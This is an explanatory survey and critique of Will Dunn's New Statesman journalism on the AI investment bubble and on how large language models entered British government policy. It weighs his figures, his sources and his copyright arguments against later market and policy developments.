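# Will Dunn's New Statesman writing on the AI industry and UK AI policy

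## Who Will Dunn is and what he has written about AI

Will Dunn is the business editor of the New Statesman, a progressive British political and cultural weekly. He has written about artificial intelligence since 2023 and makes most of his case in two long articles. In *When the AI bubble bursts* (2024), he argued that AI shares were in a bubble, with prices driven up by a story about the future rather than by earnings. In *The silent coup* (2026), he argued that the British state was handing power to large language models (LLMs) controlled by companies in the US and China. LLMs are software trained on vast amounts of text to produce language.

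Dunn usually writes about the economy, and he came to AI as a reporter on policy and money. The New Statesman lists his topics as inflation, housing, the Bank of England, the world of work and the cost of living. In 2026 he also asked in the magazine whether a change of prime minister would raise government borrowing costs, and warned readers that their pensions were moving towards SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, whether they liked it or not. An older New Statesman profile describes him as special projects editor, in charge of the Spotlight supplements, which each cover one policy area, such as housing, energy or cyber security. That work won him Launch of the Year at the 2017 British Society of Magazine Editors awards.

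His work on AI includes the following, in order of date:

- September 2023: Dunn's *The AI that solved climate change* is a short story, told by a consultant to the Conservative Party, about a prime minister who thinks he has found the key to the world's survival and may only be playing with the latest ChatGPT.
- October 2023: Dunn's *Trapped in the AI echo chamber* is a review of *The Coming Wave* by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Dunn likens chatbots to an echo and asks whose interests the industry's warnings about its own products serve.
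- August 2024: in *When the AI bubble bursts*, Dunn compares AI investment with the railway mania of the 19th century and the dot-com boom.
- July 2025: Dunn's *Magic and divination in the age of AI* is a sketch, a short comic report, of an evening in a London bookshop where a Google DeepMind computer scientist shared a sofa with a tarot reader.
- April 2026: in *The silent coup*, Dunn reports on how AI spread through Whitehall and Parliament. On the day it came out he discussed it with Tom McTague, the magazine's editor-in-chief, on the podcast episode New Statesman's *AI is embedded in the British state* (2026).
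- May 2026: the technology critic Paris Marx, in *The UK Government's AI Obsession Is a Big Risk*, interviewed him for the podcast Tech Won't Save Us about laws drafted with chatbots and Britain's reliance on American technology.
- June 2026: Dunn's *At SXSW London, politicians and Paddington's dad take to the stage* is a sketch of a festival where ministers and actors discussed AI in front of an audience mostly on expenses.
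- July 2026: Dunn's *Paul Marshall's Arc conference bends towards AI* is another sketch, this time of a conference associated with the hedge-fund manager Paul Marshall.

The sketches are best read as comedy. In one from SXSW, Dunn insults the AI industry as "dedicated to stealing all human creativity". He makes the same complaint with evidence in the 2024 article, where he quotes OpenAI executives who would not say whether they had trained a video generator on YouTube. Ella Dorn also scoffs at the industry in the New Statesman (2026). After returning from the London AI Summit, she found that a company whose business model had puzzled her had already raised $85m.

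### The governments he writes about

Dunn's articles span three prime ministers. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, a few weeks after Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, took office. In 2023 Sunak's government set up the AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, and that November it held an international summit on AI risk at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. The same week, Sunak interviewed Elon Musk on stage at Lancaster House. The New Statesman's *Sunak's softball interview with Elon Musk was embarrassing to watch* (2023) described the event from the press seats. Nine months later, in the bubble article, Dunn recalled the interview, with "our last prime minister" nodding and smiling as a billionaire predicted the end of all jobs.

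(The institute causes some confusion in his writing. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. In *The silent coup* Dunn uses the new name when he describes its founding under Sunak, and the old name further down, in a list of bodies that were competing for control of AI policy. They are one organisation.)

Labour won the general election in July 2024, and by Dunn's account Keir Starmer's new cabinet committed itself to AI at a meeting that November. The public commitment came in January 2025 with the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which made 50 recommendations for growing the AI industry and getting the public sector to use its products. Opinion on the plan split early. The Social Market Foundation's *How to power AI* (2025) called it a crucial first step but warned that expensive energy and slow planning permission could drive data centres abroad. William Cullerne Bown,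 in *Into the kill zone*, saw Labour's approach as "win after win after win" for the big technology companies, though he added that the Conservatives had tended to yield to them too. Dunn sides with Cullerne Bown. He also thinks the pattern began before Labour, and traces it to Dominic Cummings, who arrived in Downing Street in 2019 as Boris Johnson's chief adviser.

Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer as prime minister by July 2026, when ARTICLE 19 (2026), a free-expression organisation, and other campaigners wrote to urge him to unhook the economy from Big Tech. *The silent coup* had come out three months earlier. Its ministers are Starmer's or his predecessors', and its central charge is that they were too keen on AI. Burnham's critics on AI have complained of something close to the reverse. The headline charge in Andrew Orlowski's spiked column, *Andy the NPC is clueless about AI* (2026),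 is that the prime minister wants to save the world from a killer AI that does not exist. Tom Ough (2026), in *Analogue Andy doesn't get AI*, faulted him for not understanding the technology. Dunn's description of how officials use AI may well still hold, since officials and contracts outlast prime ministers, but the cabinet whose mood he described has gone.

### Language models and foundation models

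Much of Dunn's argument rests on a particular account of what an LLM does, so the mechanics matter.

Developers cut text into tokens, which are short strings of characters, often parts of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and calculates how relevant each token in a passage is to the others. It uses this to calculate a probability for every token that might come next, given all the tokens so far. In training, the developers run the model over enormous quantities of text and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. To write, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats the process.

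At this stage, a model does little more than continue text. To turn it into a chatbot, developers train it further by having people (or other models standing in for people) compare its answers, then adjusting it towards the preferred ones. More recently, companies have added a third kind of training, on problems whose answers a computer can check. This training rewards the model when it gets a sum right or writes a program that runs.

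In the 2023 review, Dunn wrote that the model calculates the sequence of tokens with the highest probability of "being accepted as a good output". He has used roughly the same wording since, and in *The silent coup* he makes the stronger claim that LLMs are built "not to calculate, but to convince". This conflates the stages of training. Acceptance by a user fairly describes training on human ratings, but it poorly describes the first stage, where the target is simply the next piece of text, and it misses the third, where a persuasive wrong answer earns no reward. His premise is most plausible for the kind of use he worries about most, prose for ministers and MPs, because nobody can check a speech or a briefing the way a computer checks a sum.

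A foundation model (Dunn writes "foundational model") is a large general-purpose model on which other products are built. ChatGPT, for example, is a product built on the GPT models. A firm selling an AI tool to a school or a ministry has usually not trained its own model. Its tool sends the user's text to the model owner's computers, along with standing instructions called a system prompt, and displays what comes back. The owner can retrain the model, raise its price or withdraw it, and neither the firm nor the ministry has much say. Dunn calls AI "a matter of sovereignty" because of this arrangement.

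Dunn slightly overstates the dependence on foreign models when he writes, near the start of *The silent coup*, that the products we call AI are "all" built on American and Chinese models. Later in the same article he praises France for having Mistral. Governments also have an option between owning a model and renting one, because some developers publish their models for anyone to download, as Dunn noted of Meta in 2024. A government that runs such a model on its own machines need not fear that the maker will switch it off. But the makers would still have chosen the training data and decided which answers to reward, and those choices are a large part of what bothers Dunn.

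### How he reports

In the bubble article, Dunn compares what companies spend with what they earn, as a business reporter would. He cites an estimate by David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, that AI would have to bring in $600bn for each year of spending at the 2024 rate. He compares this with the 2022 revenue of the whole US oil and gas extraction industry, which was $513bn. The comparison shows the size of the bet, but it depends on Cahn's estimate and doesn't account for how fast AI revenue might grow. Dunn makes such comparisons even in his jokes. When the trade minister at SXSW calls the actor Hugh Bonneville one of Britain's biggest exports, Dunn cites the £600m of fuel that Britain sells to the EU each month.

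In a newsletter introducing *The silent coup*, Dunn says he spent a year on dozens of interviews for it with current and former ministers, officials and advisers, technologists and MPs. Most asked not to be named so that they could speak freely. Those he quotes by name include three people who had worked in government: Simon Case, who as cabinet secretary was Britain's most senior civil servant; James Phillips, a neuroscientist who joined Downing Street under Cummings; and Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister. He also names outsiders, including the linguist Emily Bender and Kobi Hackenburg, who led a study of how persuasive chatbots are. Much of the testimony about what happens inside departments therefore comes from unnamed people.

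Dunn has good reasons to use anonymous sources. Serving officials rarely criticise their own departments on the record, so a reporter who refused to grant anonymity would hear mainly from the press office. Dunn knows who his sources are and can judge whether they were in a position to know. When several of them separately describe the same thing, that is some evidence that it is true.

Readers, though, can judge each speaker only by Dunn's description. The most dramatic quotation, "This is a war", comes from someone "involved at the highest level in the government's use of AI" in the article, and from a former No 10 adviser in the newsletter. Both descriptions could fit one person, but readers still can't tell what that person's job was, what they stood to gain, or whether they are also the source of other unnamed quotations in the article.

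Dunn opens by reporting that text from an LLM has made its way into an act of parliament, and he quotes one of the officials who knew about it. He names neither the act nor the passage, so outsiders cannot check whether the software wrote one definition or several pages, or how heavily a human drafter revised the result. Case, a former cabinet secretary, defended the idea of using AI to write legislation on the record and asked why anyone would resist it, but his opinion of the practice does not confirm that it happened in this case.

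Some of Dunn's sources also had grudges. He describes a struggle over AI policy in which staff at the Government Digital Service thought an AI minister made as much sense as a minister for email, while officials at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology thought the digital service was "asleep at the wheel". The two sides were competing for money and staff, so their remarks are weak evidence about which was incompetent, though they clearly show mutual contempt. To his credit, Dunn prints denials when he has them. Science department officials feared that the Cabinet Office could see what they typed into the government's internal chatbot, and a Cabinet Office source told him that it couldn't, and "wouldn't have been interested anyway".

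Dunn's own questions deserve the same scrutiny. In almost every interview, he asked whether it was paranoid to suggest that wholesale adoption of AI hands power to models built in the US and China, and he reports that even the keenest advocates found the argument reasonable. This is unsurprising, because calling an argument reasonable concedes much less than calling it correct, and few people will tell a journalist to his face that he is paranoid.

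In the article, Dunn counts more than £476m in government contracts for AI consultancy, mostly since 2022, and 60 members of the House of Lords with a declarable interest in an AI company. A sceptic could check both figures against the contract notices and the Lords register of interests. Dunn has to rely on his interviews to address what the contracts bought and whether any of those peers changed a policy.

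## Why Dunn thinks the AI boom is a bubble

Dunn published *When the AI bubble bursts* in August 2024, two weeks after a bad day for technology shares. He argued that a story was keeping their prices high, citing past manias, the gap between companies' spending and earnings, disappointed office workers, and a claim that developers had run out of text to train on. He also objected on moral grounds that the boom relied on other people's property, and he suggested a date on which the crash might have begun.

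### How often new technology brings a bubble

His first example is Charles Darwin, who bought railway shares during the mania of the 19th century. By the time Darwin sold them in 1852, he and his wife had lost nearly £800, or about £94,000 in today's money, but the railways still transformed Britain. Similarly, tech shares fell by almost 80% between March 2000 and October 2002, after the dot-com boom, but the internet kept growing. Dunn also notes that people were slow to recognise that crash. A week after it began, the New York Times reported that the Nasdaq, the exchange that lists many American tech companies, had bounced back.

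He then cites, without naming it, a study that found bubbles around three in four innovations. The study is *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (2018), by Alina Sorescu, Sorin Sorescu, Will Armstrong and colleagues. They examined the share prices of the companies behind 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000, looking for a rapid rise followed by a fall, and found this pattern in 73% of cases.

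Dunn has the number right, but he leaves out two findings that complicate it. More radical innovations tended to have bigger bubbles, and shareholders who held on through an entire bubble, including the crash, still beat the market. *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018), a summary from the study's publisher, INFORMS, reports the researchers' view that innovating firms could benefit from bubbles because they can raise money on better terms while prices are high.

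The 73% rate is for major innovations, chosen long after everyone knew they were major. Anyone who applies it to generative AI assumes that AI belongs in the same class as the railways. But elsewhere in the article, Dunn calls generative AI "a system for making weird pictures, lazy sales emails and bad essays". The study supports the view that AI is important and its shares are overpriced, but not the view that AI is a dud.

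### The $600bn sum

The figure that Dunn set beside the sales of American oil and gas comes from David Cahn's post of June 2024, Sequoia Capital's *AI’s $600B Question*. Cahn wanted to know how much customers would have to pay for AI to justify one year of spending on data centres. He got there in three steps:

1. Start with a year of sales at Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, at its forecast rate. Working back from Cahn's answer, this was about $150bn.
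2. Double it, because chips make up about half the cost of a data centre. Energy, buildings and backup generators make up the rest. That gives $300bn.
3. Double it again, because the businesses that rent this computing power have to make money too. Cahn assumed that they need a gross margin of 50%, meaning that half their revenue is left after they have paid for the computing. That gives $600bn.

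Cahn then allowed for possible future AI revenue of $10bn a year each for Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta, and $5bn each for six other companies. He called these assumptions generous, but still found a shortfall of about $500bn. OpenAI, which had the largest share of actual AI revenue, was making $3.4bn.

Dunn wrote that companies needed the $600bn "to make any profit at all", which is too strong because the third step includes a healthy margin. Revenue of $300bn would have paid for the data centres, but not for the staff and research of the companies using them.

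The comparison with oil and gas also mixes annual and lifetime revenue. The $513bn is what that industry turned over in one year, while Cahn's $600bn, as he spelled out two years later, is what one year's data centres must bring in over their whole lifetime. If the equipment lasts five years, the data centres of 2024 needed to earn $120bn a year, well short of the oil and gas industry's turnover. But if companies keep building at the same rate, by the fifth year they have five generations of data centres to pay for, and the requirement reaches $600bn a year. Dunn's comparison therefore works only if the boom continues, and the companies did go on to spend much more.

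Cahn drew a milder conclusion than Dunn did. He expected AI to create "a huge amount of economic value" and thought that a crash would mainly hurt investors, while founders would gain from cheap computing. But he was gloomier than Dunn about the railway analogy. The owner of the only track between two cities can charge for it for decades, whereas computing power is closer to a commodity and chips soon become outdated. Cahn expected Nvidia's next chip to perform 2.5 times better for 25% more money, which would double the performance per dollar. Investors who overbuild data centres may be left with much less than the railway shareholders were.

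Dunn also cites a June 2024 report by the investment bank Goldman Sachs for the argument that "truly transformative changes" would not come quickly, and treats it as a sign that financial institutions were losing enthusiasm for AI. The quotation is from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist whom the bank had interviewed, as City AM's *Goldman Sachs* made clear. The bank's own staff disagreed in Goldman Sachs (2024). Jim Covello, its head of global equity research, said AI wasn't designed to solve the complex problems that would justify its cost, while his colleague Kash Rangan thought this wave of investment more promising than earlier ones.

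### Whether the tools helped at work

As evidence that AI was losing its appeal, Dunn reported that 77% of 2,500 workers surveyed said generative AI had added to their workload. The survey appears in *From Burnout to Balance* (Monahan and Burlacu, 2024), a report for the research arm of Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. The 77% refers only to AI users among the 625 full-time employees in the survey, not to all 2,500 respondents, half of whom were executives and a quarter freelancers.

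The 77% are employees who said that AI had added to their work "in at least one way", which could mean checking its output (39%), learning to use it (23%) or getting more tasks from their boss (21%). Someone who spent an hour learning a tool and then saved ten could be among them. In the same survey, 65% of employees believed that AI could increase productivity.

Upwork also had a commercial interest in the findings. Its first recommendation to employers was to use "nontraditional talent", chiefly freelancers. Its research partner, Workplace Intelligence, later presented the project as a publicity success in its *Case Study*, which quotes Upwork's delight at more than 60 media headlines. The answers may still be true, but they are poor support for a claim about a whole technology.

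Upwork repeated the survey a year later and got the opposite headline result. In its *From Tools to Teammates Study* (2025), employees who used AI reported a 40% boost in productivity on average, though 88% of those with the biggest gains also said they were burned out. Both surveys had the same sponsor and asked people to grade their own output, so a reader who distrusts the first has the same reasons to distrust the second. British estimates can be even less reliable. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, drew criticism in 2024 for asking ChatGPT which public-sector tasks AI could do.

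Companies' spending decisions are better evidence. Dunn mentions a pharmaceutical company that dropped AI tools for 500 workers because the slides looked like "middle-school presentations". According to beSpacific's *A CIO canceled a Microsoft AI deal*, the company had tried Microsoft's Copilot for six months from late 2023. Another drugmaker, Amgen, announced in spring 2024 that it would buy Copilot for 20,000 staff. It also stopped favouring Copilot, but switched to ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Is Wowing Office Workers, Posing a Problem for Microsoft* (2025) reports that Amgen expanded its use of ChatGPT after seeing the technology improve. By May 2026, the complaint had moved from quality to cost. Microsoft was cancelling its own staff's licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, because they used it so much, according to Fortune (2026).

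Dunn was right to scoff at the idea that AI was about to eliminate all jobs. US unemployment was 4% in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, though Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) quotes an economist who attributed the latest fall mostly to people leaving the workforce. A national rate can also hide job losses in particular trades or among new graduates.

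### Running out of text

Dunn expected the products to stop improving because he thought developers had run out of new text to train them on. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, told him that the models had improved quickly because developers went from training on a tenth of the internet to training on nearly all of it. "And now they've run out," Marcus said.

Marcus may have been broadly right about the supply of text, but developers had another way to improve models, so the conclusion didn't follow. Five weeks after Dunn's article, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Its training relied on problems whose answers a computer can check, and developers can make more of those without more text from the internet.

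Results since then show that AI progress has not stalled. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, tested AI agents on real freelance projects and found that the best agent's work was at least as good as a professional's on 2.5% of them. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% on the same index for its newest public model. OpenAI's models, which Dunn described as writing bad essays, have since produced original mathematics. In May 2026 one of them disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946.

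Progress has been uneven, in a way that means Dunn could still be right. George Lee, an optimist at Goldman Sachs, points out in the bank's *The AI Investment Boom* (2026) that coding is probably the best application for AI because a machine can verify the result, and that other fields may be harder.

### Other people's property

Dunn's moral charge against the AI companies concerns how they meet their need for text. In March 2024 an interviewer asked Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, whether the company had trained its video generator Sora on YouTube videos. "I'm actually not sure about that," she said. Dunn compares her to a sausage company's head of product who doesn't know whether the sausages contain pork. Two months later Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, also declined to answer and spoke of the need for "an entirely different social contract". Then Mustafa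 Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, told CNBC that since the nineties the internet's social contract had allowed anyone to copy what they found there as fair use, or "freeware".

Dunn replies that in the original social contract, as described by Thomas Hobbes and John Locke, a basic reason to have a government is to stop people from taking other people's things. He adds that countries around the world have laws against "theft by finding", so where a thing is found makes no difference.

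This argument works well against Suleyman, who was wrong about the law, since putting a photograph online does not give up the copyright in it. It works less well as a general argument. Locke held that people own things before there is a state to protect them, but Hobbes thought that property exists only where a sovereign has decided who owns what. On Hobbes's view, whether training is theft depends on the copyright statute. Copying also differs from taking a wallet, because the owner still has the original. Dunn's own example of prosecution, the file-sharing service Napster, was brought down by civil suits for copyright infringement.

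AI companies have a better, narrower reply than Suleyman's. They argue that training is fair use because a model learns patterns from a work and does not republish it. Fair use is an American doctrine that permits some copying without permission, depending on its purpose, the nature of the work, how much is copied and the effect on the market for the original. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge accepted this argument for books that Anthropic had bought but, in line with Dunn's criticism, not for the pirated copies that it had kept in a library. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5bn to settle.

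Britain has no general fair-use rule. The Labour government proposed to let AI companies train on copyrighted works unless the owner opted out. *AI, copyright and the UK's creative industries* (2025), from Cambridge's Bennett Institute for Public Policy, urged ministers to drop the idea, warning that offshore companies would scrape British work for endless reuse. By June 2025 there was still no settlement. Jonathan Camrose, who had handled the issue as a Conservative minister, explained in the New Statesman that months of talks had convinced him a government could satisfy the creators or the AI labs, but not both. He added, in *The government is moving too slowly on AI*, that a developer who disliked British law could train abroad. The High Court case *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) supported his point, because Getty dropped its claim about training for lack of evidence that any had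 taken place in Britain.

### Altman's parrot

Dunn thinks the philosophy behind all this is that personhood is nothing special, and that Silicon Valley is using it to persuade itself that it can't be stealing from people. He draws this from a December 2022 tweet in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Critics of LLMs use "stochastic parrot" as a put-down, meaning a machine that strings words together by probability without understanding them. Dunn takes Altman to mean that you are "no more human than his chatbot".

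One tweet isn't enough evidence for that conclusion. Altman was most likely turning an insult around by suggesting that if predicting words makes a machine a parrot, people may be parrots too. That claim about how people produce language may well be false, but someone could believe it and still think that people have rights and that novelists should be paid. Dunn also offers no evidence that others in the industry share the idea or that it shaped what they did with copyrighted work. Avoiding licence fees is enough of a motive. Dunn's complaint about property doesn't depend on the tweet.

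### What happened after 24 July 2024

On 24 July 2024 the Nasdaq-100, an index of 100 large companies, lost a trillion dollars in value as investors asked when AI would add to companies' earnings. Dunn suggested that people might remember the date as they remember 10 March 2000.

The index closed that day at about 19,000. It fell further over the next two weeks and again in April 2025, during Donald Trump's trade war, but recovered both times. On 1 December 2026 it closed at 27,523.77, according to APA's *US-Börsen* (2026), which is about 45% above its July 2024 close. Nvidia was worth roughly $2.8tn on that day in July 2024 and became the first $5tn company in October 2025. Dot-com shares lost almost 80% of their value over 31 months, but there had been no such crash 28 months after July 2024.

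AI stocks have since fallen sharply. The broader Nasdaq composite set a record of 27,122.09 on 21 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and US Treasury yields retreat* (2026). On 20 November it fell by 5.3% in a day. Troise and Veiga (2026), in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*, partly blamed worries that AI companies' valuations and heavy spending were unjustified, which is Dunn's thesis almost word for word. The market rebounded, then fell again. On 4 December Nvidia lost 7.81% and the composite ended about 11% below its September record, by Xinhua's figures.

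Dunn's point about the New York Times applies here, because nobody can yet say whether this is a dip or the beginning of the crash. But a crash now would be different from the one he proposed. The Nasdaq-100 would have to fall about 30% from its 1 December level just to return to where it stood on his date.

Dunn ends the article by predicting that the "billionaire class" will not allow the bubble to pop. This makes his argument hard to disprove, because a crash would prove him right and the absence of one could be attributed to billionaires' intervention. Still, the general worry is no longer unusual. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* cites a Bank of England warning of a "sudden correction" and reports that Altman himself has agreed that investors are "overexcited about AI".

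### Whether the spending pays back

Dunn's doubts about revenue have held up better than the date he gave. He reported that OpenAI could lose up to $5bn in 2024. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9bn on revenue of $10bn, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Anthropic came much closer to breaking even. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) gives its revenue for the quarter as $17bn, up from $1.4bn a year earlier, and its operating loss as $567m.

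These figures refute one of Dunn's arguments. He quoted Marcus asking how OpenAI could ever make money when Meta was giving its models away, like a taxi firm whose rival charges nothing. Customers have proved willing to pay a great deal for better models. It is unclear whether they will pay enough, because the amount needed has also risen. In *AI's $1.5T Question* (2026), Cahn repeated his calculation and got $1.5tn for a single year's spending and roughly $3tn for all spending since ChatGPT.

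At the third quarter's rate, OpenAI and Anthropic were together taking in about $108bn a year. If data centres last five years, those built in 2026 alone need $300bn a year in revenue. Google, Microsoft and others also sell AI, so the true gap is smaller, and revenue that grows twelvefold in a year could close it quickly. Cahn now sees a clearer route to payback than when he began these calculations in 2023, because of coding. But he expects his method to understate the revenue needed from now on, because memory prices have soared and because it is based on Nvidia's sales and so excludes other companies' AI chips. Fast growth is not assured either. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50bn at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months and nearly 20% below its internal target.

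Covello, the Goldman sceptic of 2024, later conceded on Goldman Sachs' podcast that he had underestimated how many consumers would take up AI, and he called the technology's progress incredible. He had also expected the big cloud companies to cut their spending if their shares lagged, but the shares lagged and the companies spent more. Yet he said he was at least as doubtful about the economics as before, because the chipmakers were taking the profits while their customers lost money. Lee replied that AI companies had reached in about three years the revenue that took cloud computing more than 15. But Lee agreed that AI would have to create new industries to earn back the $7tn to $8tn he expected companies to spend, because taking business from existing ones would not be enough. Covello's test is whether the businesses that buy AI make or save money by using it, and he thought that "it's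 still early" would be a poor answer in another two years.

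## How AI entered the British government, in Dunn's account

In *The silent coup*, Dunn describes ministers who, like the investors in his earlier article, believed a story about AI. A cabinet short of money heard that AI could make the state cheaper and faster, and committed to using it without discussing how it would do this. Advisers who had wanted for years to end the civil service's control over what ministers hear helped bring this about, as did companies selling AI.

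### The promise of savings

Dunn's account centres on a cabinet meeting in November 2024, at which Patrick Vallance, then science minister, introduced Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had just won a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 2023 Hassabis had briefed Sunak on existential risk from AI, the risk that it would cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. He was more cheerful with Starmer's cabinet, telling them that AI would produce growth and take over much of civil servants' administrative work. Simon Case, who was there as cabinet secretary, told Dunn that ministers had just learned how hard governing is and saw AI as "the way out of this problem".

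This is one man's impression, but he attended the meeting and spoke on the record. Dunn's dating is less reliable. He writes that the government agreed its commitment to AI at this meeting, "long before" the public heard of it. But ministers had announced in July 2024, within weeks of the election, that Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who had also advised Sunak, would write an AI Opportunities Action Plan. They published it two months after the cabinet meeting. The policy therefore began before ministers had had much time to despair, and the rest of the cabinet probably came round to it at the November meeting. Dunn also reports that Starmer had already been talking in private to Hassabis, Clifford and Tony Blair.

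Dunn quotes two estimates of the savings: £37bn a year from the Tony Blair Institute, and £45bn from Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. Only the £37bn is for AI alone.

The Tony Blair Institute asked ChatGPT which tasks AI could do, and concluded in *The potential impact of AI on the public sector workforce* that AI could save a fifth of public-sector working time. It then lowered the estimate to a sixth by excluding workers such as nurses, who would use the time to give better care and do less unpaid overtime. That sixth is worth £41bn a year in wages if the public sector uses AI to the "fullest possible extent". Technology, training and redundancy payments would cost about £4bn a year, which leaves Dunn's figure of £37bn.

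The subtraction mixes two periods, because the £4bn is an average for this parliament, when the institute expected much smaller savings. Dunton (2024), in *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs*, reported that the institute forecast savings of £10bn a year by the end of this parliament and £34bn by the end of the next. The institute also acknowledged that about 1.15 million jobs would go. Dunn complains that the cabinet did not discuss what the savings implied, and he could have made more of the job losses, since the government can only cut its wage bill by employing fewer people or paying them less.

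Kyle credited AI with the gains from all digitisation when he called it "a £45bn jackpot", as Dunn reports. The figure comes from the UK government's *State of digital government review*, which the consultancy Bain & Co. delivered, according to The Stack's *HMG sees £45 billion jackpot if it gets it right*. It is an estimate of what the public sector would gain each year from "full potential digitisation". Verdict quotes the review's list of gains, which includes AI-driven automation alongside simpler processes, cheaper digital channels and less fraud. The list has no separate figure for AI, and much of the rest is ordinary computing that doesn't need an LLM, such as putting paper forms online. In a press release, the UK government blamed the missing £45bn on outdated technology and said that people could not use nearly half of public services online.

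Dunn takes the £45bn estimate at face value too, and adds that it would cut government borrowing by a third. It would if it were all cash, but the estimate includes productivity benefits, which can be things like shorter queues. In April 2025 a member of the Lords asked whether the official forecasts included the £45bn. Lord Livermore, a Treasury minister, called it a "long-term potential" benefit, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025).

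Advocates can make a more modest case without either figure. *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (2024), from the Alan Turing Institute, estimates that central government handles about a billion transactions with citizens a year, of which 143 million are complex but repetitive. Saving one minute on each of these would free about 2.4 million hours, equivalent to roughly 1,400 full-time staff. Saving an hour on each would free the equivalent of about 84,000. The larger saving would be well worth having, but at £50,000 per employee it comes to about £4bn, so most of the £45bn would have to come from elsewhere, such as hospitals and councils.

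Kyle (2025) said in *Peter Kyle’s speech at CityWeek 2025* that civil servants who tried Microsoft's Copilot had saved 26 minutes a day. That is about 6% of a working day, a third of what the Blair institute had projected, and this was an early version of the technology. But the civil servants had estimated their own savings, and when the Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own Copilot trial, it did not find robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity.

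### What the government committed to

Clifford's plan recommends a twentyfold increase in public computing power for AI research by 2030, "growth zones" where data centres get quicker access to power and planning permission, and a national library of public data. Departments should look for promising AI products, pilot them and spread the ones that work. The plan also calls for a unit to back British AI companies, so Clifford was aware of the ownership problem that troubles Dunn.

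Dunn reports that, months before the cabinet meeting, Clifford had also said that government had no convenient "holes" for AI to plug, and that the savings would come only from "ripping up" and rebuilding parts of the state.

In the Spending Review of June 2025, Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, committed £2bn to the plan. Dunn counted 38 mentions of AI in the review. An adviser who had pushed hard for AI told him they had felt "reasonably confident" of a good outcome, which Dunn takes as a sign of how well organised the enthusiasts were. He contrasts the £2bn with the real-terms cuts of at least 16% that departments had to make by 2029-30. The contrast is less stark than it looks, because the 16% applied only to administration budgets, which pay for back-office staff and running costs.

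By January 2026 ministers had named growth zones in Oxfordshire, north-east England and Wales, and researchers were using a new supercomputer in Bristol that Sunak's government had ordered. Six months later, however, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) wrote in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that some data-centre projects faced fifteen-year waits for a grid connection, and that north-east England still did not have the thousands of jobs it had been promised.

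### The struggle inside Whitehall

Dunn begins his account of AI in Whitehall with Dominic Cummings, who wore an OpenAI T-shirt on his first day in Downing Street in July 2019. In January 2020 Cummings advertised for "weirdos and misfits", and No 10 set up a data science team, 10DS, under the technologist Laura Gilbert.

Dunn saw 10DS's direct access to ministers as its most important feature. A former senior civil servant told him that in the 1990s ministers had been "prisoners of their officials", because every document and phone call went through the civil service. With 10DS, a prime minister could have figures at hand that disproved what a permanent secretary, the top official in a department, had just said.

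This explains why some people in government welcomed AI as a way to fight the bureaucracy, but it is only loosely connected with LLMs. Cummings left in November 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and Gilbert's team offered ministers data analysis. A minister who uses good figures to overrule an official gains power from that official, which voters may well approve of, since they can remove the minister. Dunn fears a different shift, in which a minister who relies on a chatbot's summary may cede some power to the company that trained the model, but he conflates the two. StationLM's *The UK Government’s AI Obsession is a Big Risk w/ Will Dunn* (2026), a summary of his podcast interview with Paris Marx, presents AI chiefly as a tool for ministers to get round the civil service.

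Cummings's circle brought warnings about AI as well as enthusiasm. Henry de Zoete, who had worked with him on the Vote Leave campaign, joined No 10 in 2022 and told Case that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had warned the White House that they did not fully understand their own models. He arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing. In early 2023 Sam Altman met Sunak and played him a convincing deepfake.

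After ChatGPT made AI fashionable, a contest began over who should run AI policy. Dunn lists a new department, a new minister and half a dozen offices and councils, none with authority over other departments. One of his sources said staff at the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology spent months with no office or email addresses. Another said the Office for AI "published nothing in 2023".

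Dunn leaves out Labour's response to this. Say reported in *Government digital functions move to DSIT* that after the 2024 election, ministers moved three of the rivals, the Government Digital Service, the Central Digital and Data Office and the Incubator for AI, from the Cabinet Office into the science department. The muddle Dunn describes happened mostly in the Conservatives' last two years in office, but a reader of his article could easily think it was still going on in 2026.

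### Contracts, peers and former ministers

The outside interests in Dunn's account look smaller in context. The £476m of AI consultancy contracts he cites would come to about £120m a year if spread over four years. That would be less than 1% of the £14.5bn that, according to The Stack, the government spends each year on technology contractors and consultants. The 60 peers with an interest in an AI company are fewer than one in ten members of the House of Lords, and a declarable interest can be anything from a directorship to a large shareholding.

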